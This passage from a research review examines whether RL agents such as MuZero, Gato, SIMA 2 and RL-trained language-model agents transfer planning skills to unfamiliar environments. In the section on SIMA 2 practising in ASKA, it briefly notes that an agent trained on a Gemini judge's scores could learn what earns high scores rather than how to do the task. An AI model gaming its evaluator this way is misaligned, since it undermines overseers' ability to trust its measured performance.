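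The unseen tasks in Meta-World's ML-10 benchmark include unfamiliar objects. On these tasks, the agent that explored and learned with MuZero was slightly ahead of an agent trained from scratch for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames, but then lost its lead. The agents with a Q-learning phase learned more slowly than the one trained from scratch, so their earlier experience seems to have hindered them. Walker and colleagues think that the agents could reuse only what they knew about the arm, and that this was not enough.

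Anand and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuned agents did beat agents trained from scratch on the same benchmark. The two studies differ in several ways, but their results may differ partly because Anand and colleagues' agents had earned rewards on the training tasks, while Walker and colleagues' had only explored. The earlier agents may have carried over practised skills, such as reaching for an object, more than an understanding of how objects behave.

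Results from the three environments suggest that a world model is most useful for the second degree of novelty, where the goal changes but the rules stay the same. New objects in Meta-World are closer to the third degree because they behave in ways the model has not learned.

### Search in unfamiliar grids

Later work has tried to design planners that generalise better. Mingde Zhao's 2025 thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that represents a small grid world as a set of objects. For each action it imagines, the agent selects up to eight relevant objects, and its model predicts only how those will change. For a step forward, for example, the contents of the square ahead matter and most other squares do not.

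Zhao compared it with a planner that considers every object, a reactive agent, and a background planner in the style of the second maze agent. The agents trained on newly generated grids with some lava squares, then attempted unfamiliar grids at four difficulty levels. Each agent had 20 training runs, far more than in most of the MuZero comparisons.

In familiar grids, the reactive agent chose good actions slightly more often than the decision-time planner. In unfamiliar grids, the planner that selected objects had the highest success rate. Background planning did not significantly improve on the reactive agent, even in an idealised version that marked the upper limit for such methods. The decision-time planner's advantage appeared only when the environment changed, so training scores would not have revealed it.

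Zhao's thesis also reports a test in which the planner trained as usual but did not plan in the unfamiliar grids. Its success rate fell, so search was helping at test time. It still did better than the reactive agent, which means that planning during training had also improved the network. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding about training, but search at test time played a larger role in Zhao's results.

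The planner did best in unfamiliar grids when it chose at random which imagined path to extend next. Extending the path with the highest estimated value worked significantly worse. For MuZero, the learned suggestions kept the search away from the model's errors. In Zhao's grids, the model remained fairly accurate, but the value estimates seem to have overfitted to the training grids. Whether guidance helps a planner in a new environment may therefore depend on whether its model or its estimates of what is worth doing generalise better.

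The grids were at most 10 by 10 and kept the same movement rules. Five planning steps worked best. Zhao repeated the comparison with different moves but trained new agents for it, so no agent had to transfer its planning to new rules. A later part of the thesis covers planners that propose intermediate states as targets. These planners often pursue unreachable targets, and adding a learned feasibility check improved several of them.

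### Changed physics

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) changed the environment's rules, but only by degrees. They compared the planner TD-MPC2 with two widely used reactive methods, PPO and SAC, on 18 control tasks with simulated bodies. They trained each method at five levels of domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the agent learns to cope with a range of conditions.

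At the lowest level of training variation, the physics stayed fixed. At the next level, body mass ranged from 0.85 to 1.15 times its normal value, and at the highest, from 0.5 to 1.8 times. Friction, joint damping, motor strength and limb length also varied. The harder of the two zero-shot tests used masses between 0.70 and 0.85 or between 1.15 and 1.30 times normal, with similar shifts in the other settings. These values lie just outside the narrow training range and well inside the widest one, so agents trained on the narrow range had to extrapolate, while those trained on the widest had to interpolate.

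None of the three methods had a consistent advantage, and all could benefit from randomised training. Wider randomisation did not reliably help, even when it covered the test conditions. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, agents trained on the narrow range did well in conditions absent from their training. Hamed and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which a wider range covers more conditions but makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice in each condition.

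The comparison is less controlled than Anand and colleagues' because PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 differ in much more than planning. Hamed and colleagues also report transfer only for the best of each method's training runs, so their results don't show how much the runs varied. Still, one would expect this result if TD-MPC2's model is no more robust than a learned policy.

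## Agents trained on demonstrations: Gato and SIMA

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of people or other programs doing a task, rather than by trial and error. Training adjusts the agent's weights until it predicts the recorded actions well. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded action as the correct response to the situation that preceded it. Recordings from very different environments can share one format, so developers can train a generalist agent, a single network with one set of weights, on hundreds of tasks.

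Imitation also makes planning harder to detect. If the recorded expert planned its moves, the recordings contain good plans, and an agent that copies them can look far-sighted without comparing possible futures itself. In Hamrick and colleagues' tests, for example, MuZero's policy network, which had learned to copy the agent's search, reached about 90% of the full agent's score with the search turned off.

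### One sequence for 604 tasks

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a network called Gato to play Atari games, control simulated bodies, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption pictures and hold simple conversations. Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and has about 1.2 billion weights. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are the units a language model works with, and predicts the next one. Its developers convert each kind of data differently:

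- They split text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and read them row by row.
- They write button presses as whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- They rescale continuous quantities, such as joint angles and forces, to lie between −1 and 1, sort them into 1,024 equal bins, and number the bins from 32,000 upwards. A rescaled force of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

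For each step of an episode, the sequence contains the observation, a separator and then the action. In the six-cell maze, it would contain a picture of START, a separator, "up", a picture of A, a separator and "right". To act, Gato takes the sequence so far as input and produces the tokens of its next action one at a time. The environment then returns a new observation, which is added to the end of the sequence.

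For a sequence of tokens s₁ to s_L, training minimises

−Σₗ m(l) × log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁),

where m(l) is 1 if token l is text or an action and 0 if it belongs to any other kind of observation. The formula contains no reward. Rewards matter only beforehand, when the developers discard episodes that scored less than 80% of the expert's level. The formula also ignores Gato's predictions of images and sensor readings, so nothing directly trains it to predict what an action will lead to. Gato has no search procedure either. By design, it is a reactive policy, although a network of this size could in principle learn some planning of its own.

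Some tasks share the same scenery and controls, so Gato needs a prompt that identifies the task. In training, the developers began a quarter of the sequences with an excerpt from another episode of the same task. Half of these excerpts come from the end of an episode, where the goal is often visible. In tests, the prompt is a successful demonstration of the task.

Gato's training set covered 604 tasks, and most of the control data came from specialist reinforcement learning agents. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the tasks, on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the specialist's score. It scored above 80% on 35 of Meta-World's 45 robot-arm tasks. In 23 Atari games, it reached at least the average human score.

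These figures show that one set of weights can hold many skills, but they come from tasks that Gato trained on. Sharing the weights also lowered performance on Atari. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 games, almost twice as many as Gato. They suspect that a larger Gato would do better, but they kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

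### What pretraining added on new tasks

Reed and colleagues tested Gato on new tasks by removing all data for four tasks from the training set, then fine-tuning the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared four starting points: training on all the remaining data, training only on data from the same family of environments, training only on text and images, and no earlier training. They used a version with 364 million weights to save computation.

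| Held-out task | Effect of training on all the data | Effect of training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result, ahead of same-family data | No benefit |
| Assembly with a robot arm | Best result, slightly but consistently ahead of same-family data | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Near the maximum, but so was same-family data alone | Some benefit |
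| The Atari game *Boxing* | No benefit; the untrained network seemed to do best | No benefit |

Experience from unrelated environments helped with the first two tasks, which were new to the agent. Neither task uses images, so the benefit presumably came from having learned to handle streams of numbers and control signals, which many of the training tasks also require and which needn't involve planning.

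The apple task gives more direct evidence about what carried over. Training on text and images helped with this task, even though that data contains no recorded actions. Reed and colleagues suggest that the task's natural-looking pictures let the network reuse what it had learned from captioning photographs. The ability that transferred here was probably recognising things.

*Boxing* is the closest of the four to the experiment that was not run with MuZero, in which a network trained on some Atari games would have to play another. Gato had trained on dozens of other Atari games, but this gave it no advantage in *Boxing*. Reed and colleagues attribute this to the game's unusual appearance, and they cite earlier work which found that Atari games differ too much in visuals, controls and strategy for easy transfer. One game is a small sample, but the result does not support the idea that Gato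 had learned a general way of playing.

The largest benefit came on a real robot. All of Gato's block-stacking data showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. Reed and colleagues then collected 500 demonstrations, nearly three hours' worth, of stacking blue on green with shapes that Gato had not handled, and added some simulated demonstrations. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained only on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but the stack almost never held.

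This changes the goal but not the rules, which is the second degree of novelty. Both tasks have the same plan, to pick up one block and put it on another, and the demonstrations showed which blocks to use. Gato's earlier training seems to have supplied the fine motor control that the untrained network lacked.

Reed and colleagues would have preferred Gato to learn new tasks from a demonstration in its prompt, without fine-tuning, but prompting made no significant difference in early tests on new environments. They attribute this to Gato's short context, which limits it to reading 1,024 tokens at once. At full size, the robot's two camera images alone would take up 128 tokens per timestep, so fewer than eight timesteps would fit. The robot acts 20 times a second, so these would cover less than half a second of a 20-second episode. *RoboCat* (2023), which built on Gato's architecture, also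 used fine-tuning and adapted to new objects, behaviours and robot arms with 100 to 1,000 demonstrations.

### Following a demonstration in an unseen game

A year later, another group (Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues, 2023) got prompting to work in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*. They trained transformers on 12 games from Procgen and tested them on the other four, then did the same with 12 training and four test tasks from MiniHack, a set of dungeon puzzles. The controls stayed the same, but the rules, rewards and appearance changed. For example, one training game is about eating smaller fish, while a test game is about jumping between ledges and avoiding bombs. This is a test of the third degree, and the network's weights stayed fixed during testing.

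The main change was that each training sequence contained several complete episodes from the same level, so the network could predict actions better by using the earlier episodes. In a preliminary experiment, Raparthy and colleagues trained two networks on 100,000 levels of one dungeon task, then gave each a single demonstration of a different task, a labyrinth. The network trained on groups of episodes earned an average return of 0.78, compared with −0.32 for the one trained on single episodes.

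Performance generally rose as the number of demonstrations increased from one to seven. But the demonstrations came from the level the agent then had to play, so they showed it a working solution. If the environment were fully predictable, the agent could replay a demonstration.

Raparthy and colleagues prevented this by making the controls unreliable. At each step, the environment could repeat the previous action whatever the agent chose. In their MiniHack experiments the chance of this was 10%, which gives a run of 30 moves only about a 4% chance of avoiding every repeat. They also tested a lookup table that finds the current state in the demonstrations and copies the expert's action. The table has no action to copy once a repeated move takes the agent somewhere the expert never went. The transformer outperformed the table in MiniHack, so it could also cope with positions near the demonstrated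 route. In the Procgen game *Plunder*, the two did about equally well.

The agents therefore transferred a skill at using demonstrations to new games. This skill is general and involves more than copying, but an agent that has it does not need to find a plan. An agent without demonstrations faces a harder problem in this respect, because it must learn what works from its own attempts.

For eight unseen MiniHack tasks, Raparthy and colleagues compared the agent's return with how often it copied the expert in states that appeared in the demonstration. The results fell into four groups:

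- In the labyrinth and one memory task, the agent copied accurately and did well.
- In two large mazes, it did well but copied little, so it must have relied mostly on knowledge in its weights. A smaller maze of the same type was in its training set.
- In a river crossing and a harder memory task, it copied accurately but scored poorly, because a single mistake could put it in a position with no way back.
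- In a lava crossing and a large hide-and-seek task, it neither copied accurately nor did well.

The two large mazes are the most interesting for planning, because the agent apparently found its own way through. However, only their size was new, and a learned rule for following corridors might be enough to solve them. The river results show why planning would matter. An agent that predicted the consequences of a slip could avoid places where slips are fatal, whereas an imitating agent learns only what the expert did.

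Performance on the unseen tasks rose as the number of training tasks grew from one to eight, then levelled off. Raparthy and colleagues think that further gains may depend on how similar the training and test tasks are. One would expect this if the network mostly reuses familiar patterns.

### Imitation compared with trial and error

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with learning from demonstrations, to test which produces agents that plan more competently in new places. The experiments use Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. An agent sees through a camera and receives a target such as "5 metres north, 10 metres east". It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the target.

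One agent learned by behavioural cloning from the shortest paths between 2,000 pairs of start and goal points in each of four buildings. The other trained on the same pairs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Both chose actions with the same network design, which had a memory but no built-in search. Song tested them on new pairs of points in the same buildings and on 994 pairs in 14 unfamiliar buildings.

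Song used two measures. The success rate counts any route that reaches the target. The other, success weighted by path length (SPL), also penalises detours:

SPL = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of episodes, S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the agent's path. If the shortest path to the target is 10 metres and the agent reaches it after walking 12.5 metres, the episode counts as 0.8.

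On the routes it had trained on, the imitating agent scored about 96% in both success rate and SPL (success weighted by path length), and its SPL was well above PPO's. PPO did better on new routes in the same buildings, where it succeeded 96.75% of the time, and in unfamiliar buildings. When Song gave the imitating agent twice as many demonstrations, its SPL nearly matched PPO's, but it still succeeded less often. Whenever it reached the target, it took the shortest path.

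Song attributes the difference to stitching. Suppose an agent has walked from the kitchen to the hall and, separately, from the hall to the bedroom. Reinforcement learning could combine the two walks into a route from the kitchen to the bedroom, even if both were failed attempts to reach somewhere else. An imitator that sees only perfect walks would have far fewer pieces to combine. If this is right, trial and error builds planning competence even though the agent does no planning when it acts.

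The experiment doesn't establish that explanation. Song argues that PPO joins fragments by using its estimate of what follows a state as a learning target. But in the formula given for PPO, the target is the total reward the agent went on to collect in that episode, and the estimate is used only for comparison. A simpler possibility is that the imitator never learned to recover from mistakes, since a shortest path contains none. It would then fail whenever it drifted off course, while PPO had practised getting back. Song's advice to include noisy and imperfect demonstrations would help under either explanation.

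During training, PPO received a reward for every step that brought it closer to the target, measured along the true map, and it failed completely without this reward. Both agents therefore learned from a map that they didn't have at test time. The study is also small, with four training buildings and one algorithm of each kind.

The gap may narrow when an imitator starts from a broader set of demonstrations. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a robot navigation policy trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The policy was tested in ten scenes filled with cylinders and cubes, unlike the furnished homes it was trained in. Its success rate there was 88.1% before the reinforcement stage and 90.1% after. Over 1,010 attempts, the difference is about 20 successes, which could be chance. The policy could already transfer between two simulators before the reinforcement stage,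 which mainly made it keep a safer distance from walls.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the test. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) argues that imitation learning benchmarks often vary too little between training and testing to measure generalisation. It introduces a maze generator that controls the layout, start and goal separately and guarantees that the test mazes are distinct. The generator can also add locked doors or icy floors, so researchers could use it to test rule changes.

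### SIMA: leaving one game out

Google DeepMind's SIMA project applies imitation to commercial video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) presents the first version, SIMA 1, which takes the screen image and an English instruction as input and controls a keyboard and mouse. It learned by behavioural cloning from human play in more than ten games and research environments, including *No Man's Sky*, a space exploration game, and *Valheim*, a survival game set in a Norse world.

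Most of SIMA 1's instructions were for tasks a player can complete in about 10 seconds, such as "go to your ship" or "cut the potato". The developers chose short tasks partly because the same small steps recur in many games. For anything longer, a user has to supply the right sequence of instructions and so does most of the planning. SIMA 1's scores therefore mainly measure how well it carries out single steps.

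To test transfer, SIMA's developers held out one environment at a time, trained an agent on the rest, and tested it on the one held out. They compared this agent with a specialist trained only on the held-out environment. They also tested an agent that received no instructions, to see how much it could achieve by doing what people usually do in the game.

The agents nearly always beat this no-instruction baseline in the environment left out of their training, and sometimes matched or beat the specialist. They could walk downhill or pick up an object of a named colour, and it helped that most games use the left mouse button to grab things. They did worse at skills specific to the omitted game. The specialists tended to have the opposite strengths, so two agents could earn similar scores by succeeding at different tasks.

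Most of these tests were flawed because every agent used the same pretrained vision components, which the developers had tuned on images from several of the games. An agent's vision system could therefore have adapted to the look of a game the agent had never played. *Goat Simulator 3* was the exception, because the developers had not used its images in the tuning. There too, the agent that had never trained on the game did about as well as the specialist. However, the developers had relatively little data for *Goat Simulator 3*, so its specialist was probably a weak baseline.

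The strongest transfer was to WorldLab, a research environment. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* gives three reasons: WorldLab's tests cover many general skills, WorldLab shares software with other training environments, and the WorldLab specialist learned partly from outdated versions of it. The first two mean that WorldLab was more familiar than a new game would be, and the third makes the specialist an easier baseline.

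The agent that trained on nearly all the environments outperformed the specialists by 67% on average. Training on other games therefore helped in games that the agent also trained on, which is the kind of transfer between training tasks claimed for ScaleZero on Atari. Even so, the agent succeeded only 34% of the time on a set of *No Man's Sky* tasks, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for the agent without instructions.

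### SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft

The second version builds on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model from Google. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes how the developers trained it further in two stages.

The model first learned by imitation, mostly from recordings of people playing the games. The developers added a much smaller set of "bridge data", for which the larger Gemini Pro wrote reasoning and dialogue to accompany successful play. They also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's general abilities. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning in the ten training environments only, on tasks whose success a program could check.

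SIMA 2 outputs text that can include private reasoning, remarks to the user, key presses and mouse movements. Its average success rate across its training environments was about twice that of SIMA 1, which had not trained on all of them, and close to that of experienced human players. The tests were also stricter than before, which made accidental successes less likely. In some, the sign of success had to stay on the screen for several seconds, and in others, the agent failed if it kept acting after it had finished.

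The developers kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of training for testing. ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village. The Minecraft test used 50 tasks from the MineDojo challenge set, each with 15 starting situations. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 in both games by "over 10%", which probably means percentage points, because SIMA 1 could do very little in either. SIMA 1 managed only two kinds of MineDojo task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories.

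The number of categories is a better guide to the range of things SIMA 2 can sometimes do than to how reliably it does them, so it does not amount to a 52% success rate. If one success is enough for a category to count, an agent with a 10% chance of success in each of 15 attempts would get credit for the category 79% of the time.

For comparison, the developers recruited video game players who had never played these two games. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of 16 sampled MineDojo tasks and 32% of 25 sampled ASKA tasks. The developers conclude that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a person playing these games for the first time.

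The paper also warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people more often failed by running out of time, while the agents explored poorly. A slow but sound plan and a fruitless search both count as failures, although they differ as evidence of planning competence.

The comparison also leaves out rapid learning, which is a large part of what makes human planning transfer so well. The developers used only first attempts because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. A fairer test of adaptation would follow people and agents over ten or twenty tasks.

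### Where SIMA 2's success came from

Gemini's pretraining on text and images was not enough for it to play the games, so SIMA 2's improvement also depended on further training. The developers tested ordinary Gemini models, without any game training, in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts.

But the further training may have taught SIMA 2 to use the controls rather than to plan, with the knowledge of what to do coming from Gemini. An untuned model may know that it needs wood for a fire and still be unable to steer towards a tree with small mouse movements. The comparison also used the training environments, so it doesn't show how much the tuning or Gemini contributed in ASKA or Minecraft. Comparing SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 would not separate their contributions either, because the two agents differ in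 network, data and training method.

Minecraft is a doubtful test of whether an agent built on a language model can handle unfamiliar rules, because guides, videos and discussions of the game are widely available. The developers included it to see how far SIMA 2 could draw on Gemini's existing knowledge. Carrying out the steps in a new visual setting is still an achievement, but it does not require the agent to work out how the game functions.

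ASKA is better in this respect, because it became available only in June 2024 and much less has been written about it. However, its mechanics are not very new. SIMA 2 trained on *Valheim*, another survival game with a Norse theme, and SIMA 2's developers say that ASKA shares many high-level skills with the training games, including gathering resources, crafting, building and combat. Success at such tasks could be interpolation between familiar games. ASKA's crafting menu was quite different from theirs, and SIMA 2 initially struggled with it.

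The most unusual game was *The Gunk*, in which the player cleans up a polluted planet with a handheld suction tool. SIMA 2 had never used such a tool, but it inferred from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it should hold down the left mouse button. This looks like a small case of transfer at the third degree, though the words gave a strong hint and games often use the left button.

SIMA 2 completed the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk* while a person gave it instructions and determined the order of the steps. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that SIMA 2 can carry out instructions in an unfamiliar game, but much weaker evidence of whether it could have planned the steps itself.

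SIMA 2's written reasoning does not prove that it plans. When the developers told it to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house, which required interpreting the instruction. In ASKA, it said it would look around, then noticed a possible campfire and went to check. These remarks match its actions, but the agent may have learned partly to narrate, because Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning in the bridge data for actions that a player had already taken. Reinforcement learning could since have made the reasoning useful. Researchers could test this by switching the reasoning off, or replacing it with a different plan, and seeing whether the agent's actions changed.

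In another set-up, Gemini Pro processes the recent video at regular intervals, keeps a written summary, and sends instructions to SIMA 2. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a multi-step diagram. The language model makes the plan, much as the human user did for SIMA 1, and SIMA 2 carries it out. The developers show this in selected examples and give no success rates. They acknowledge that SIMA 2 itself has a short memory and still has trouble with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning.

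### Learning after arrival

The developers also let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA. One Gemini model generated tasks that the agent could attempt from where it was, and another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeated.

The first test of SIMA 2's improvement used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening particular menus. The agent initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

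This isn't zero-shot transfer, because the agent's weights changed and it practised the same tasks used to measure it. The result shows that SIMA 2 started with enough competence to produce useful practice. Testing whether its experience with earlier games made it learn faster would require putting an agent without that experience through the same process. The scores also need some caution, because the same Gemini-based system judged both the practice and the results. An agent trained this way can learn what earns high scores from that system as well as how to do the task, although the developers had adjusted the scoring to match human preferences.

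Two further tests are less open to this objection. In the first, the agent practised on tasks that Gemini chose, and then a person instructed it through the early stages of ASKA. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The second used Genie 3, a world model that generates explorable scenes from a description. SIMA 2 practised mainly navigation in generated city scenes, and its scores then rose on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised. Gemini was again the judge. Finding a red mushroom in a forest after practising with a lollipop in a sweet shop shows transfer to new surroundings, though the basic rules of moving and looking stayed the same.

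### Minecraft through code

In October 2026, four Google DeepMind agents based on a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, finished Minecraft by defeating its final boss. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that they took about 27 hours, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Nobody assigned them roles or gave them a strategy. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* explains that they controlled their characters with code instead of watching the screen and pressing keys. The software library they used for this also gave them structured information about their surroundings.

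The agents kept up a plan through thousands of dependent steps, far beyond anything reported for SIMA 2. This contrast fits the idea that mouse and keyboard control caused much of the untuned Gemini models' difficulty, although Gemini 4 Argon is also a newer model. But the result comes from one documented run on the easy setting, in a game that language models know well from their training data, so it is stronger evidence of planning competence than of transfer to unfamiliar rules.

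The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that DeepMind thinks worlds generated by Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, could train agents such as SIMA. Developers could vary the surroundings almost without limit, but a scene stays consistent for at most two minutes. That is long enough to practise finding a mushroom, but too short for a task like building a village.

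## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can act as an agent if a program describes each situation to it in text and carries out the commands it writes, such as "open fridge". Developers often train these agents further with reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. AlphaZero and DreamerV3 started reinforcement learning with random weights, but a language model has already learned from text that fridges open and often hold apples. It may therefore do fairly well in an environment it wasn't trained in, even if the reinforcement learning didn't help. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers compare the agent's scores in other environments before and after it.

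Two studies that make this comparison use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The agent attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward R with the others:

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, A is about 1.7 for the successes and −0.6 for the failures. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from the task. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

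### Gains in one environment and in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, in five environments:

- In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- In TextCraft, it makes Minecraft items by following recipes.
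- In ALFWorld, it does household chores, such as heating food and putting it away.
- In BabyAI, it moves around a grid to find objects and open doors.

All five environments use text, so the same network can act in each without modification. But their rules, commands and descriptions differ, so moving between them is a change of the fourth degree.

Xi and colleagues first tested agents on new tasks within the same environment. They classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the 7B model solved them before training. Training that model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. In SearchQA, the hard-task score rose only from 10.4 to 21.1. Training on easy BabyAI tasks also cut the number of turns the 3B model took per task from 11 to about 4. Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, although this order gave the best overall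 score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

Each agent then attempted the other four environments without further training. The table shows how many points its score changed, first for the 3B model and then for the 7B model.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
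| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

Agents using the 3B model gained an average of 51 points in the environment where they trained and 3.3 in the others. Those using the 7B model gained 41 and 3.4.

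The largest gain elsewhere came from SearchQA training, which raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. In one example Xi and colleagues examined, the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained agent wrote a more focused query and found the relevant details in the results. The agent carried over a useful skill at looking things up, which needn't involve planning.

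Agents improved more readily in TextCraft and BabyAI, which need little outside knowledge, than in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to strict rules about valid commands and a lack of helpful feedback. In ALFWorld, every invalid command produces the message "Nothing happens", so an agent with the right plan but the wrong wording gets no hint about what to fix.

Training on BabyAI gave the worst result, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on the list and struggled to write valid commands without one. If they are right, the drop comes from a mismatch between interfaces and may reveal little about the agent's ability to plan. However, they inferred this from individual cases and did not test it by removing the list. An unreviewed student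 project at Stanford trained a 3B model with and without the list and found no difference in transfer to ALFWorld, though success there was near zero in every condition.

The 3B results also fit this explanation poorly, since that model trained with the same list and its WebShop score still rose from 15.3 to 28.4. In six of the table's 20 transfers, one model improved while the other got worse. Each score averages eight attempts per task, but this averaging doesn't capture variation between training runs, so many of the smaller changes may be noise.

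Some errors suggest that agents had trouble keeping track of a task in a new environment. Xi and colleagues used another language model to classify failures. In WebShop, contradictions such as forgetting results or repeating finished steps accounted for 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% of those by agents trained elsewhere.

They also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second. The model usually kept most of its skill in the first. Further training in WebShop easily repaired the damage from BabyAI, raising the WebShop score from 10.3 to 83.6. But the earlier training improved the final score in the second environment in only five of 20 pairs, compared with training there alone. It may still have made learning faster, which final scores don't measure.

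### Which training environments preserve other skills

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for features of a training environment that predict how well an agent does in other environments. They trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The four were WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, where agents carry out experiments in a simulated laboratory.

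The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two better models to start from. They trained the first briefly by reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the second to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the first model's attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

In 16 of 18 comparisons, further training in one environment lowered success in another. Training in ALFWorld, for example, cut the first agent's WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%. The agent had already practised in WebShop, so this drop is forgetting rather than failed transfer to a new environment. Sokoban was the only environment in which neither agent had already practised. The results therefore mostly show which training environments damage existing skills least.

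Liu and colleagues propose that two properties matter. State information richness is how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measure by the average number of characters in an observation. Planning complexity is how hard it is to put together a long plan, which they measure by the average length of 128 attempts, counting each failure as the maximum of 50 steps. To measure robustness, they rank the trained agents in each test environment and add up the ranks, so a lower total is better.

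| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average steps | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two best environments have fairly long observations and attempts, while WebShop has short attempts and ALFWorld has short observations. But four environments are too few to establish a pattern. The rank correlation with robustness is 0.4 for observation length in characters and 0.6 for attempt length in steps, where 1 would be a perfect match. A random ordering would match at least that well 38% and 21% of the time, respectively. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative, not conclusive.

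Their measure of planning complexity also doesn't distinguish long plans from frequent failure. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle in five steps 10% of the time and otherwise fails, which counts as 50 steps. Its average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.5 steps, higher than any figure in the table, even though every solution takes only five steps. An environment could therefore score highly just because its commands confuse the agent.

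Liu and colleagues ruled out one simple alternative explanation, that agents forget less when they have learned less. They trained agents in Sokoban for twice as long, until their success there had risen by about 68 percentage points, more than agents trained in ALFWorld had gained in ALFWorld. The Sokoban agents still ranked better in other environments. Realism did not explain the results either, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved more skill in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld's household tasks did.

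They then tested information richness directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to half of the training attempts without changing the task. Success in other environments was higher with the added text in 11 of 15 comparisons. After training in WebShop, for instance, the second agent's success in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the added text and 17.0% without it. This was the only comparison in which the added text raised an agent's success above its level before the training. In the others, it only reduced the loss or didn't help.

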